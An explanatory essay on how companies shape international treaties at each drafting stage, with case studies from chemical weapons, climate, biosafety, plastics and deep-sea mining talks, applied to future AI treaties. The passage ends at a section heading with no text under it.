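# Industry influence on the drafting of binding international AI treaties

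## How is a treaty written, and at which points can a company act?

A binding treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law for those that ratify it. Companies cannot sign one, but many treaties change what companies may make, sell or release, because each state that joins has to carry out its duties through national law, which applies to the firms on its territory. Companies in tobacco, chemicals, oil shipping and other hazardous trades have therefore tried to shape treaties while states were drafting them. AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), are now in a similar position. The only binding international treaty on AI so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and its duties apply to companies only in part.

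Most treaties go through similar stages: a mandate, a negotiating committee, a first draft, a long period of disputed text, adoption, signature, ratification, and then years of further decisions by the states that joined. A company can act at each stage, but it has to persuade different people each time. The Geneva talks that led to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are a useful guide to this process because *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) described the procedure in detail while the talks were still going on.

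### From the mandate to the first draft

A negotiation begins when a body of states gives a committee a mandate, a written instruction that sets the subject and how far the committee may go. In Geneva, the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 40 states, set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980, and in 1984 it told a committee to work out a full convention, "except for its final drafting". Most delegations later wanted to strike those words and to add the use of chemical weapons to the mandate, alongside their development, production and stockpiling. The United States in particular refused, without giving a public reason, and the mandate stayed as it was.

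Governments settle a negotiating mandate largely in their capitals, before delegates have a draft to debate. A company that wants to prevent talks, or to keep its products out of them, lobbies ministries at home. Keeping a subject out is easier at this stage than later, because a delegation that wants to add a missing subject must first reopen the mandate.

The committee consists of states, and its rules determine who else may have a seat as an observer, an expert or a member of a national delegation. Observers may attend and usually speak, but not vote. Access varies a good deal. The Conference on Disarmament let non-governmental organisations send it written communications, which the secretariat kept and gave to any delegation that asked for them. The Council of Europe's committee on AI was more open. It admitted private-sector representatives alongside the 46 member states, which held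 the votes, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025).

Next, someone has to write a draft. The Geneva negotiators compiled 18 elements of a possible treaty in 1981 and 24 in 1982, but the text took shape only in 1984, when the United States submitted a complete draft and the committee based the structure of its own text on it. Bernauer found that this structure had barely changed by the end of 1989. A first draft sets the order of topics and the default wording, and anyone who wants something else has to argue for the change. At this stage, the useful contacts for a company are the chair, the secretariat and whichever delegation is writing the draft. Ready-made wording is most helpful to a small delegation with no specialists of its own.

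### Disputed text and the consensus rule

Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. *Texts*, by Allan and Chasek, describes how a newcomer to an environmental negotiation may wonder about the brackets on the screen and why delegates are arguing over "should" and "shall". "Shall" normally creates a legal duty, while "should" makes a recommendation. A negotiators' handbook on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, explains this vocabulary and the different roles of states and observers.

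The Geneva committee called its draft the "rolling text" and updated it at the end of each session. Wording that every delegation accepted went in without brackets. Wording could go in with brackets if delegations offered rival versions or if even one of them objected, and footnotes recorded reservations. New provisions often started in an informal "non-paper" inside a working group, moved to an appendix of the committee's report, and entered the draft itself later. Each move needed consensus. A company can supply the wording of a non-paper, but a delegation has to put it forward. A company can also help a delegation keep brackets in place by giving it technical reasons to continue objecting.

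States close the text of a treaty by adopting it. Under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), adoption requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the text. At an international conference, however, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many negotiations choose consensus, which means a text is adopted if no state formally objects. Companies have reason to lobby over the choice of rule, because a firm with the reliable support of one government gains far more from consensus than from a vote.

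Consensus gives each state the power to block. In 1989 one Arab country kept Israel out of the chemical weapons committee by refusing its request to join, and Iraq got in only after Iran dropped its resistance. Under such a rule, a company that wants to stop a clause needs only one government to hold out, whether forty or two hundred delegations are taking part. The natural candidate is its home state, where it has its headquarters and whose government may defend its interests. The American chemical industry appealed to its home government. In October 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of US chemical manufacturing, announced its support for the chemical weapons convention and urged the US government to press for the protection of confidential business information during inspections. It also opposed extending the planned inspections of civilian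 production.

The power to block has limits. Better Climate Governance (2021), a policy brief on the UN climate talks, distinguishes consensus from unanimity because under consensus a state may record its strong opposition and then "stand aside" so that the others can go ahead. A chair who reads the rule this way forces the objector to choose between standing aside and openly obstructing the whole meeting. Governments have other business with one another and do not like to hold out alone for long over one company's clause. The majority may also take the subject to a different forum that decides by vote.

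### Signature, ratification and what follows

States then sign the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties yet, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It becomes a party once it has ratified the treaty, by depositing a formal instrument of consent, and the treaty has entered into force for that state. The time between signature and ratification lets governments seek approval at home and pass the laws they will need, and there is generally no deadline for ratifying.

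Ministers and legislators decide whether to ratify a treaty, so a company can lobby them to reject it, delay it, or attach a reservation, which is a statement by which a state seeks to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision. The prospect of ratification also affects the drafting. A government's position abroad often depends on how far groups and institutions at home support a rule, as Vormedal (2011) argues of the climate talks in *States and Markets in Global Environmental Governance*. Negotiators who expect a hostile legislature have reason to write a text that it might accept. Planning for ratification can also help a treaty. Bernauer expected early dialogue with the chemical industry to make approval by national parliaments easier, because it could remove sources of opposition in advance.

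Drafting continues after a treaty takes effect. The parties meet regularly, interpret unclear provisions, adopt technical rules and sometimes amend the text. The chemical weapons draft provided for a conference of all parties, a smaller executive council and a technical secretariat with inspectors. Fewer journalists and ministers follow such meetings than follow a treaty's adoption, and the questions are more technical. This favours participants with expertise and a permanent staff, which companies often have.

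### Framework conventions, protocols and the details of scope

States that agree on a problem but not on its remedy often begin with a framework convention. It sets out aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves precise obligations to a later protocol, a separate treaty linked to the convention. The UN climate convention of 1992 created the basic institutions for further bargaining, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding limits on emissions for industrialised countries. A state can join the convention but not the protocol, as the United States did. Vormedal reports wide agreement that US opposition severely hampered the climate regime. A company can therefore welcome a framework convention without giving up much, and keep its resources for the protocol. But the framework also creates a permanent forum where other states can press for stricter rules, so an early agreement with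 little content can still lead to a strong regime.

An annex forms part of the treaty and usually holds lists, figures and procedures. In Geneva, the main articles kept their structure from 1984 onwards, while delegations revised the annexes considerably and added new ones. They sorted the chemicals into three schedules, each with different rules, so a plant's exposure to inspection depended heavily on which schedule its chemicals were in.

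This is how scope, the actors, products and activities to which a treaty's duties apply, usually gets decided. The headline duty tends to be broad and fairly easy to support. Who has to obey it depends on three kinds of detail:

- Definitions fix what the key words cover. The chemical weapons draft had to define "toxic chemical" and "purposes not prohibited by the Convention", since industry uses many of the substances that armies could use.
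- Thresholds set a quantity, size or level of risk below which a duty does not apply.
- Exemptions remove something that the definition would otherwise catch. The chemical weapons negotiators agreed that each state could keep one small facility to make highly lethal chemicals for such ends as research on protection.

A carve-out is a clause that removes an actor or activity from a treaty's scope. It can be an explicit exception or a narrow definition. Some carve-outs are sensible, since a treaty that banned every toxic chemical would be unworkable. But they are also an efficient target for a company, because a few words in a definition can exempt a whole class of products without changing the treaty's main obligation.

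### Presence, access and influence

Accounts of industry lobbying often fail to distinguish three things that need separate evidence. Presence means that a company or its association has a seat. Counts of industry delegates, such as those campaigners publish for the UN plastics talks, measure only presence. Access is the ability to see drafts, attend meetings and speak to negotiators. A company or association can have access without a seat. The chemical associations had no seat in the Conference on Disarmament, but from 1987 their representatives met its negotiators in Geneva several times. A seat can also bring little access if delegates settle the disputed text in small closed groups.

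Influence is a change in the text, or in its adoption, that would not have happened without the company's action. This is a stricter standard than the one that Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed for non-governmental organisations. They hold that influence has occurred when an organisation intentionally passes on information that alters the behaviour of negotiators. A delegate who repeats a company's argument in a speech would meet their standard. If the text stays the same and states adopt it anyway, the company has had no influence in the narrower sense. Researchers commonly adapt such frameworks to their own questions, as the handbook chapter *Frameworks* (2023) recommends, and for companies and treaty texts four questions are enough:

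1. What did the company ask for? A submission, letter or position paper with a date on it is the best evidence. General support for "workable rules" is too vague to trace.
2. Whom did it reach? The request has to have got to somebody who could act on it, such as a delegation, a chair or a minister.
3. What changed in the text? The answer requires a comparison of drafts from before and after the contact. The removal of a proposal counts as a change, and so does the survival of a clause that other states tried to delete.
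4. Do state interests explain the change equally well? If they do, influence remains possible, but the evidence cannot show it.

Most claims of influence are hard to defend on the fourth question. *The Turn to Mechanisms and Process* (2013), a paper on how international institutions affect states, warns that scholars often neglect "equifinality", the possibility that different causes lead to the same outcome. For example, the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism awards tradable credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and the parties had to decide whether projects that capture and bury carbon dioxide should qualify. *The Influence of Business and Industry NGOs in the Negotiation* (Vormedal, 2008) examined the part that business groups played. But the European Union, Saudi Arabia, Japan, Canada, Norway and South Africa also expressed interest in including the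 technology, according to Down To Earth's *Trading schemes*, while Brazil feared that it would crowd out other projects. A decision in favour of carbon capture would have matched the wishes of both firms and several governments, so the match alone would not show that the firms had influenced it.

The test can err in either direction. It misses cases where negotiators never propose a rule because they expect industry to fight it, since there is no request or draft to compare. A state's interests are also not wholly independent of its companies. A government may oppose a clause because a large employer has argued against it for ten years. The most useful evidence on this point is usually the government's position before the company approached it.

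To see how the questions work, suppose the first draft of an AI treaty reads: "Each Party shall require independent testing of every AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations." (Operations are the calculations a computer performs during training, and their number is a rough measure of a model's scale.) The adopted version reads: "Each Party shall require independent testing of every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations and released to the public." The threshold is now ten times higher, and the requirement no longer covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. Suppose also that one developer had asked for both changes.

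| Question | Higher threshold | "Released to the public" |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer's submission in March asks for 10^26 | The same submission contains these exact words |
| Contact | The developer meets its home state's delegation in April | The same meeting |
| Change in the text | The figure rises in June | The home state proposes the words in June, and they go in |
| State interests | Three states without any AI developers had proposed 10^26 in January, because their regulators could not test more models | No state had raised the point before April, and the home state had earlier favoured testing all models |

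The developer got what it wanted both times. Its influence on the threshold cannot be shown, because other states had proposed the same figure two months before its submission, for reasons unrelated to the company. The case that it influenced the words on public release is strong, because the home state reversed its position after the meeting and used the developer's own language. That case would weaken if a memorandum from February showed that the home state's defence ministry had asked to keep its own unreleased models out of testing. The exact match in wording would still suggest that the developer had supplied the phrase, but the government would already have had its own reason to want the exemption.

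## What does a company gain by shaping a treaty?

The developer in the example wanted a higher threshold and an exemption for unreleased models, each of which would have saved it money. Avoiding costs is the most obvious motive for lobbying over a treaty. Oil and coal companies had this motive during the talks on the 1992 UN climate convention, because mandatory emissions cuts threatened their main products. More than 40 corporations and business associations had formed the Global Climate Coalition, which stressed the uncertainties of climate science and the expense of acting on it. The convention set no binding targets, which Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*, counts as a major success for the fossil fuel lobby. This claim is weak on the fourth question of the test above, because leading members of the US administration already opposed international environmental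 regulation on ideological grounds.

Companies can also avoid the costs of a treaty by lobbying their own government. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference and after intense industry lobbying, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or that set no specific commitments for developing countries. American negotiators still accepted binding targets at Kyoto. President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol in 2001, so the companies that had failed to keep binding targets out of the text avoided them in the United States, their largest home market.

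A company that sells in many countries has a reason to want a treaty, since one international rule may replace dozens of national ones. Falkner expects international firms to support common rules when these lower the cost of working under several systems at once. He describes a similar worry inside the United States, where companies faced increasingly uneven state and city climate policies. Uniform rules need not be strict, so a company may welcome a treaty and still lobby for the lowest standard that the strictest governments would accept.

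Some firms gain from a rule because it hurts their rivals more. Suppose a treaty adds $5 per tonne to one producer's costs and $20 per tonne to a competitor's, and the market price rises by $10. The first producer earns $5 more on each tonne and the second earns $10 less. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, argues that climate policies shift market share towards firms that expect low costs of adjustment. The aluminium producer Alcoa, for instance, has long advocated effective climate policy, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the 2009 US cap-and-trade bill became law.

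Trade secrets matter whenever a treaty provides for inspection or reporting. During the chemical weapons talks, the American chemical industry worried that an inspector checking a plant for weapons might also learn how it made its legal products. A company with this concern can accept the treaty's main obligation and focus on the rules on who sees the data, what they may copy and whom they may tell.

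Liability rules decide who pays for damage, and a company wants to keep its costs low and predictable. While states were discussing liability under the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on the safe handling and movement of genetically modified organisms, six large biotechnology firms proposed their own scheme for damage caused by such organisms. According to Orsini (2012), governments rejected the scheme and instead adopted a binding supplementary protocol that took nothing from the companies' proposal.

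Finally, a company under public attack may want to look responsible, though the evidence suggests that the goodwill this earns has limited political use. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants were told about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. They thought the company more moral and more credible than other participants did, but its stance on a proposed bottle-deposit law had no more effect on their opinion of the law than on the others'.

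### Firms that want opposite things

These motives can set companies in one sector against each other. Falkner accepts that business has a privileged position in world politics, since governments depend on it for investment and new technology. But he argues that companies rarely use this position together, because a treaty seldom affects them all equally. International firms may want common standards that domestic firms oppose. A company with cleaner technology may want a limit that its slower competitors cannot meet. Companies along a supply chain can disagree too. European supermarkets took genetically modified food off their shelves to reassure customers, against the wishes of biotechnology firms and North American exporters. In the ozone talks, the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals came to support international limits well before many of the domestic industries that used them.

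Supply chains can also spread opposition to regulation. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021), in *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition*, assembled a large data set of corporate political activity on climate change in the United States and found that most of the opposition came from outside the highest-emitting industries. Firms that buy from or sell to heavy emitters also expect to pay for carbon limits. A customer may therefore side with its supplier or oppose it, and researchers have to check each case.

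*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the AI supply chain as a game between two firms. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the profit. Each decides how much to invest in safety. Some versions of the game are a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms would do better if both invested more, but neither will do so alone. A legal minimum can then raise safety and leave both firms better off, which gives them a reason to ask for regulation. A weak minimum can lower safety instead. In one version, the finished product reaches a safety level of one half without any rule. If the law sets a minimum slightly below that for the specialist, the generalist cuts its own investment and the product only just meets the minimum. The game is stylised, but it shows why a developer and the firms that build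 on its models might disagree about which of them should carry a legal duty.

Divisions among companies give governments more room to act. Before Kyoto, BP's American subsidiary left the Global Climate Coalition, and insurers who feared larger claims from extreme weather called for a strong protocol. Falkner argues that after such moves, industry could no longer claim that all businesses opposed mandatory limits. Industrialised countries later agreed to cut emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels. The scientific case for action had also grown stronger by then, so the split in industry was at most one cause. The insurers had little success as lobbyists because they had no experience of climate diplomacy.

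Unity makes a corporate proposal more credible. Orsini considers it a necessary condition for governments to adopt one, and attributes the failure of the six biotechnology firms largely to the lack of support from other businesses. Joining an association does not guarantee unity. In *Thinking Transnationally, Acting Individually*, Orsini (2011) found that members of the Global Industry Coalition, the biotechnology lobby in the biosafety talks, still did most of their lobbying individually and used the coalition for tactics and information, although some scholars saw it as proof that American and European companies had overcome the disagreement between their governments. A joint statement may therefore reveal little about what each member asks of its home state. The same caution applies to AI developers, who disagree among themselves about regulation. A firm may also move from opposing a rule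 to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking, as Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue in *How foes become allies*.

### Why negotiators let companies in

Negotiators have reason to listen to companies because they need information that companies have. A delegate may have to judge whether factories can meet a limit within five years, and a small ministry may have nobody who knows. In *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) describe an exchange in which officials grant access to the policy process, and outside organisations provide expertise and tell them how the people affected are likely to react. These organisations usually charge nothing, but they have an incentive to select facts that help their cause. Officials know this and try to screen what they receive. Checking everything would take too much work, so they accept some bias in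 return for having less research to do themselves.

Tallberg and colleagues tested this idea by surveying organisations involved in five international bodies, including the central bodies of the United Nations and the Council of Europe. They approached 900 organisations and received 423 completed questionnaires. Business associations counted as non-governmental organisations, as they do at the UN. Respondents rated their own impact on policy from 1 to 10. The results supported the exchange argument at the UN and its environment programme, and partly supported it at the three regional organisations. The survey found mixed or no support for the rival explanations: money and staff, networks, and the mobilisation of public opinion.

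The survey is weaker evidence about large companies. It measured what organisations believed about their own influence, although interviews with 19 UN member-state and secretariat officials produced no evidence that business groups had understated theirs. About 70% of the organisations at the UN had 30 or fewer staff, so the weak result for resources is poor evidence about a corporation that can employ hundreds of specialists. Expertise also costs money to produce. The exchange should favour companies most where a technology is new and governments have few experts of their own, as with frontier AI.

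### Pre-emption, with numbers

A company can also try to make a treaty seem unnecessary. Pre-emption is the use of voluntary commitments to prevent, delay or weaken binding rules. Tobacco companies attempted it with Project Cerberus, their plan for a voluntary alternative to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how pre-emption can work. It adapts the theory of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market, replacing the competitor with a group of consumers who would have to spend resources to enter politics and demand a law. Firms deter the group by giving it part of what it wants, which leaves it less to campaign for.

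In an example with invented numbers, campaigners want a treaty of strictness 10, which would bring them a benefit of 100. The treaty has a 0.6 probability of passing, and the campaign costs 40. Their expected net benefit is 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20, so they campaign. The treaty would cost the firms 100 if it passed, so their expected cost is 60.

Now suppose the firms offer a voluntary programme of strictness 4 before the campaign starts, which immediately gives the campaigners a benefit of 40. The treaty would add only 60 more, worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 in expectation. A campaign still costs 40, so it would leave them 4 worse off, and they don't run one. They now have 40 instead of an expected 20, and the firms pay 25 for the programme instead of an expected 60. Both sides gain, partly because nobody spends 40 on a campaign.

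The programme has to be strict enough to prevent a campaign for the treaty. At strictness 3, the treaty would still add 70, worth 42 given its chance of passing, and the campaign would go ahead. If that chance rose to 0.9, even strictness 4 would not prevent the campaign, because the remaining 60 would be worth 54. At a chance of 0.3, the whole treaty would be worth only 30, so nobody would campaign for it and the firms would not need a programme. The model therefore predicts that companies restrain themselves more when regulation becomes more likely.

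Data on American industry fit this prediction. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that firms reduced their toxic chemical releases as membership grew. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, in which over 1,200 firms pledged to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants beyond what the law required, and found that firms were more likely to join in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. Neither study separates pre-emption from other motives, because customers and employees in such places may also care more about pollution. Companies also joined several voluntary climate programmes in the United States even when no serious regulation was in prospect.

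The good outcome reverses if protection begins only at strictness 7. The programme of strictness 4 then protects nobody, just as a four-metre wall gives no protection against a seven-metre flood. Well-informed campaigners would see that the treaty was still worth an expected 60 and would keep campaigning. Campaigners who believed that the programme gave them 40 would make the same calculation as before and stop.

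| | Campaign, no programme | Programme gives partial protection | Programme gives none, campaigners misjudge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What campaigners expect | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| What they get on average | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| What firms pay on average | 60 | 25 | 25 |

The firms save 35 in either case, so the saving alone gives them no reason to choose a programme that works.

Experiments disagree on how much companies' voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about such programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Their 2017 working-paper version reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. Kim and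 colleagues later repeated the test with members of the US public and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100. In another part of their work, learning about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides slightly raised support for regulation. Participants thought the problem was already being solved, which reduced support, but also that Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which increased it.

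The second set of experiments provides weaker evidence about treaties than it seems to, because Kim and colleagues surveyed the general public, whereas negotiations depend on officials and a small number of committed campaigners. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies reveal little about direct lobbying of regulators or how activists choose their targets.

### From one legislature to many states

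The model also leaves out much of what makes a treaty different from a domestic law. It treats the people who campaign and the people who benefit as one group, but in treaty politics a few organisations and governments often campaign for a much larger public. Someone who benefits but contributes nothing to the campaign would expect 60 from the treaty and gets 40 from the programme, so the bargain that suits the campaigners can leave that person worse off.

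A single probability of 0.6 also combines the decisions of many states into one number. Under consensus, the firms may not need to satisfy the campaigners if the programme gives one hesitant government a reason to hold out. Having many states involved can also help the campaigners, because if one government accepts the programme as sufficient, they can take the proposal to another government or to a forum that decides by vote. A programme that covers companies from only one country gives the other states little reason to drop their demands.

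Ratification adds another uncertain step. Suppose the treaty has a 0.6 chance of adoption, and its benefit depends on one home state that would ratify it with a probability of 0.5. The expected benefit falls to 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, less than the cost of the campaign. Firms that can rely on a home legislature hostile to the treaty may then avoid paying for a programme. If the parties to a framework convention meet every year, however, campaigners can try again, and firms have to keep the programme attractive for longer.

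Unequal information may be the most serious omission for AI, since the bad outcome in the example depends on campaigners misjudging the programme. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the commitments that AI developers made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit. Under these commitments, the companies define safety, assess whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results. To know whether such a programme has strictness 4 or 7, outsiders have to rely largely on the companies that benefit if the campaign stops.

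## How do companies get into the negotiating room?

Companies that want to influence a treaty have to reach the people writing it, but many negotiations do not admit companies under their own names. In the UN talks on a plastics treaty, which began in 2022, states take part as members, and intergovernmental bodies and civil society organisations attend as observers, but businesses cannot register. Yet the chemical company Dow had seven people at the Geneva session of August 2025 and ExxonMobil had six, according to CIEL's *Fossil Fuel and Petrochemical Lobbyists Overrun Plastics Treaty Negotiations INC-5.2* (2025). Company staff can enter through a trade association, a government's delegation or an expert body, or meet delegates at events around the talks. Occasionally a government lets a company speak from the government's seat.

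### Places from associations and governments

A trade association can usually register on the same terms as an environmental group and give its places to people from its member companies. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical producers in the United States, had seven people at the plastics treaty talks in Geneva. Industry representatives spoke on the first day in the plenary, the meeting of all delegations. Much of the bargaining happens in contact groups, smaller meetings that each work on part of the text. Observers in those groups could listen but not comment, according to Nation's *Kenya calls for plastics pollution deal as global talks grind on*. A lobbyist could still learn which delegation objects to a clause, and so whom to approach afterwards.

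Some associations have a permanent place at the UN. The International Chamber of Commerce has a standing invitation to observe the General Assembly and keeps an office in Geneva, as CHREN Human Rights Clinic's *Corporations in the UN Business and Human Rights Treaty Negotiations* (2025) notes. The Chamber's staff can get to know diplomats long before a negotiation starts.

Industry representatives on a national delegation have more access than observers. They can usually enter meetings that exclude observers, may see the government's instructions, and can speak if the head of delegation agrees, but they are expected to follow the government's line in public. In Geneva, CIEL found 19 fossil fuel and chemical lobbyists on six national delegations: six with Egypt, four with Kazakhstan, three each with China and Iran, two with Chile and one with the Dominican Republic. Governments can have ordinary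 reasons for such appointments. A small ministry may have no polymer chemist, and where the state owns the main petrochemical company, the same person may be both an official and an industry representative.

### Expert bodies and side meetings

Experts often serve in a personal capacity, so their nameplates do not show their past or present employers. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, has a 30-member Legal and Technical Commission. The ISA's Council, its executive body of 36 states, elects the members for their qualifications in fields such as mining, oceanography and law. The commission reviews applications to mine and has worked on the draft mining regulations that the Council debates. Somebody who has spent a career in mining is well qualified to do this but may also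 sympathise with the industry. Delegates receive the commission's recommendations as technical advice, which makes any company request behind them hard to trace.

The Council debated this problem in February 2019, when it discussed whether independent experts should review miners' environmental plans. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 February* (2019) records that the African Group wanted to keep contractors (the holders of ISA mining or exploration contracts) and the states that sponsor them out of the selection of experts. Japan preferred a list of experts nominated by states and wanted the commission to keep the power to approve mining plans.

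A similar dispute has arisen in the plastics talks. Some civil society organisations questioned the appointment of Alex Godoy-Faúndez as scientific adviser to the chair, Julio Cordano, because they believed Godoy-Faúndez had an industry background. In The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, Cordano called these concerns misplaced. He said his adviser was a professor in Chile and a reviewer for the UN's climate science panel, and had no role in shaping political positions. An industry background would not by itself show that the adviser had changed any wording.

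Companies can also reach delegates from outside the talks by paying for receptions, studies and advertising. Industry groups covered Ottawa with advertisements in favour of plastics during the plastics session there in April 2024, according to *Foxes in the Henhouse* (2024), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. A side meeting that produces a document may matter more, because advertising rarely contains treaty language. In October 2018 the ISA's secretariat held its second annual consultation with contractors in Warsaw, and the meeting's statement became an annex to an official report to the Council. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an environmental alliance, complained that not all stakeholders had taken part in writing the statement.

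Campaigners also use money this way. At the same Council session, the Pew Charitable Trusts, which was pressing for stronger environmental safeguards, offered to fund a study of how expert review might work.

### A mining company in Nauru's seat

Gerard Barron, the chief executive of the mining company DeepGreen, addressed the Council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) on 27 February 2019. *Address to ISA Council* (Barron, 2019), the published text of his speech, lists him as both the company's chief executive and a "Member of the Nauru Delegation". The Pacific state of Nauru sponsored DeepGreen's subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources, which held an exploration contract with the ISA. Private companies need a sponsoring state to obtain such a contract, so the company and the government already depended on each other.

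Nauru gave its speaking time in a debate on inspections to Barron, who did not conceal whom he worked for. He used it to talk about climate change, arguing that metal-rich nodules from the seabed could supply the batteries for electric cars with far lower emissions than mines on land. He ended by reminding the Council that it was due to finish the mining rules by July 2020. Belgium then gave its speaking time to its own contractor, the marine engineering group DEME, which also urged the Council to complete the rules by 2020. Environmental organisations spoke in the debate too.

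One of his main figures was badly wrong. He told delegates that mining on land for a billion electric cars would release over 1,800 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 50 years of global emissions. In the same speech, he cited 56 million tonnes of nickel at 23 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram, 7.1 million tonnes of cobalt at 7 kg, and 6.6 million tonnes of manganese at 2 kg, which add up to about 1.35 gigatonnes. He gave no emissions figure for the 85 million tonnes of copper, but each kilogram would have to release about 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide to reach his total. He probably meant 1.8 gigatonnes, which is about 18 days of emissions at the 37 gigatonnes a year he cited. Officials cannot check everything outside organisations tell them, but they could have caught this error with a few multiplications.

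Nauru's official position was close to the company's. Two days before Barron spoke, Leung (2019), in *Statement by Graham Leung, Head of the Nauru Delegation*, opposed a proposed ten-year delay to mining and supported the July 2020 deadline. He also asked the ISA's experts to clarify "serious harm" in the draft rules, and suggested that it might mean actions that a contractor's contract did not authorise. Under that definition, damage from authorised mining would never count as serious harm, however bad it was. The two statements do not show whether DeepGreen had anything to do with this suggestion.

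Barron's request about the deadline meets part of the four-part test, since it has a date and clearly reached the right people. It doesn't show influence, though, because the Council had already chosen July 2020 before he spoke, and Nauru had its own reasons to want mining to begin. The Council also missed that date, even though Barron's company had about as much access as a firm can get. The rules were still unfinished in July 2025, when 38 governments were calling for a pause, moratorium or ban, as Scoop reported. By then the company, now called The Metals Company, was seeking to mine under United States law instead, according to Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals*. The Council responded by investigating contractors, including Nauru Ocean Resources.

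### Counting lobbyists at the plastics talks

The best-known figures on industry presence in a treaty negotiation come from the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a legal advocacy group that wants limits on plastic production. It counted 143 fossil fuel and chemical lobbyists at the third session of the plastics talks and 196 at the fourth, in Ottawa, one of its campaign managers told the news agency IPS. CIEL's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood Final Scheduled Round of Global Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2024) counted 220 at the Busan session of November 2024. The group later revised that figure to 221, and it counted 234 at the Geneva session.

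CIEL goes line by line through the UN Environment Programme's provisional list of participants. Each entry shows the delegation with which a person registered, and sometimes a job title or a second employer. CIEL then checks the organisations' websites, lobbying databases and press coverage. It counts anyone who represents the interests of a fossil fuel or chemical company or its shareholders. This includes representatives of trade associations, and of non-profits and think tanks that receive significant industry support, have industry figures in their governance, or have a record of lobbying for pro-industry positions.

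The method probably misses some people. It depends on participants disclosing their connections, and some may prefer not to. CIEL also leaves out consumer-goods and waste companies, so a lobbyist for a drinks company that sells billions of plastic bottles would not count. Lobbyists who work only in national capitals, or between sessions, do not appear on the list either.

Other features of the count could make the figure too high. Some people who registered may not have attended. A think tank with a record of pro-industry positions may hold them sincerely and not speak for any company. CIEL also assumes that everyone on the list was trying to influence the negotiations, although some may have come mainly to report back to their employers.

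CIEL prepared its Geneva count with the support of Greenpeace, Break Free From Plastic and other groups that campaign against plastic pollution, and a large number helps their case for restricting industry access. This is a reason to check the count, and CIEL makes checking easier by explaining its method. The group's advocacy matters more for what it chose to compare the figure with. About 3,700 people had registered for Geneva. The Standard's *Geneva plastic pollution talks end in deadlock* put the number who gathered there at more than 2,600, including over 1,400 state delegates and close to 1,000 observers. The choice of comparison makes a large difference to how dominant the industry appears:

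| Group at the Geneva session | People | 234 lobbyists compared with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone registered | About 3,700 | 1 in 16 |
| Everyone who gathered (The Standard) | Over 2,600 | About 1 in 11, if all the lobbyists came |
| State delegates (The Standard) | Over 1,400 | 1 for every 6 |
| Delegations of the EU and its 27 member states (CIEL) | 233 | About equal |
| Scientists' Coalition for an Effective Plastics Treaty (CIEL) | 60 | Almost 4 to 1 |
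| Indigenous Peoples' Caucus (CIEL) | 36 | 6.5 to 1 |

CIEL's release led with the comparison to the EU, which is striking but is weak evidence about power. The 233 Europeans belonged to 28 delegations of about eight people each, with votes and the support of their ministries. The 60 scientists belonged to one coalition, and other scientists may have attended. The release gives no figure for environmental campaigners, the most natural comparison for industry lobbyists. Even if all 215 lobbyists outside the national delegations attended, they made up less than a quarter of the observers.

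Chemical and plastics associations defend their presence at the plastics treaty talks by saying that their members would have to carry out much of the treaty and know what factories can do. They say they support an agreement, but want one based on waste collection, recycling and product design, with no cap on production. Their claim to expertise is reasonable, and it gives negotiators a reason to hear them on questions such as whether a chemical has a substitute, but it does not settle how much plastic the world should make.

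### Closed meetings and a new article on scope

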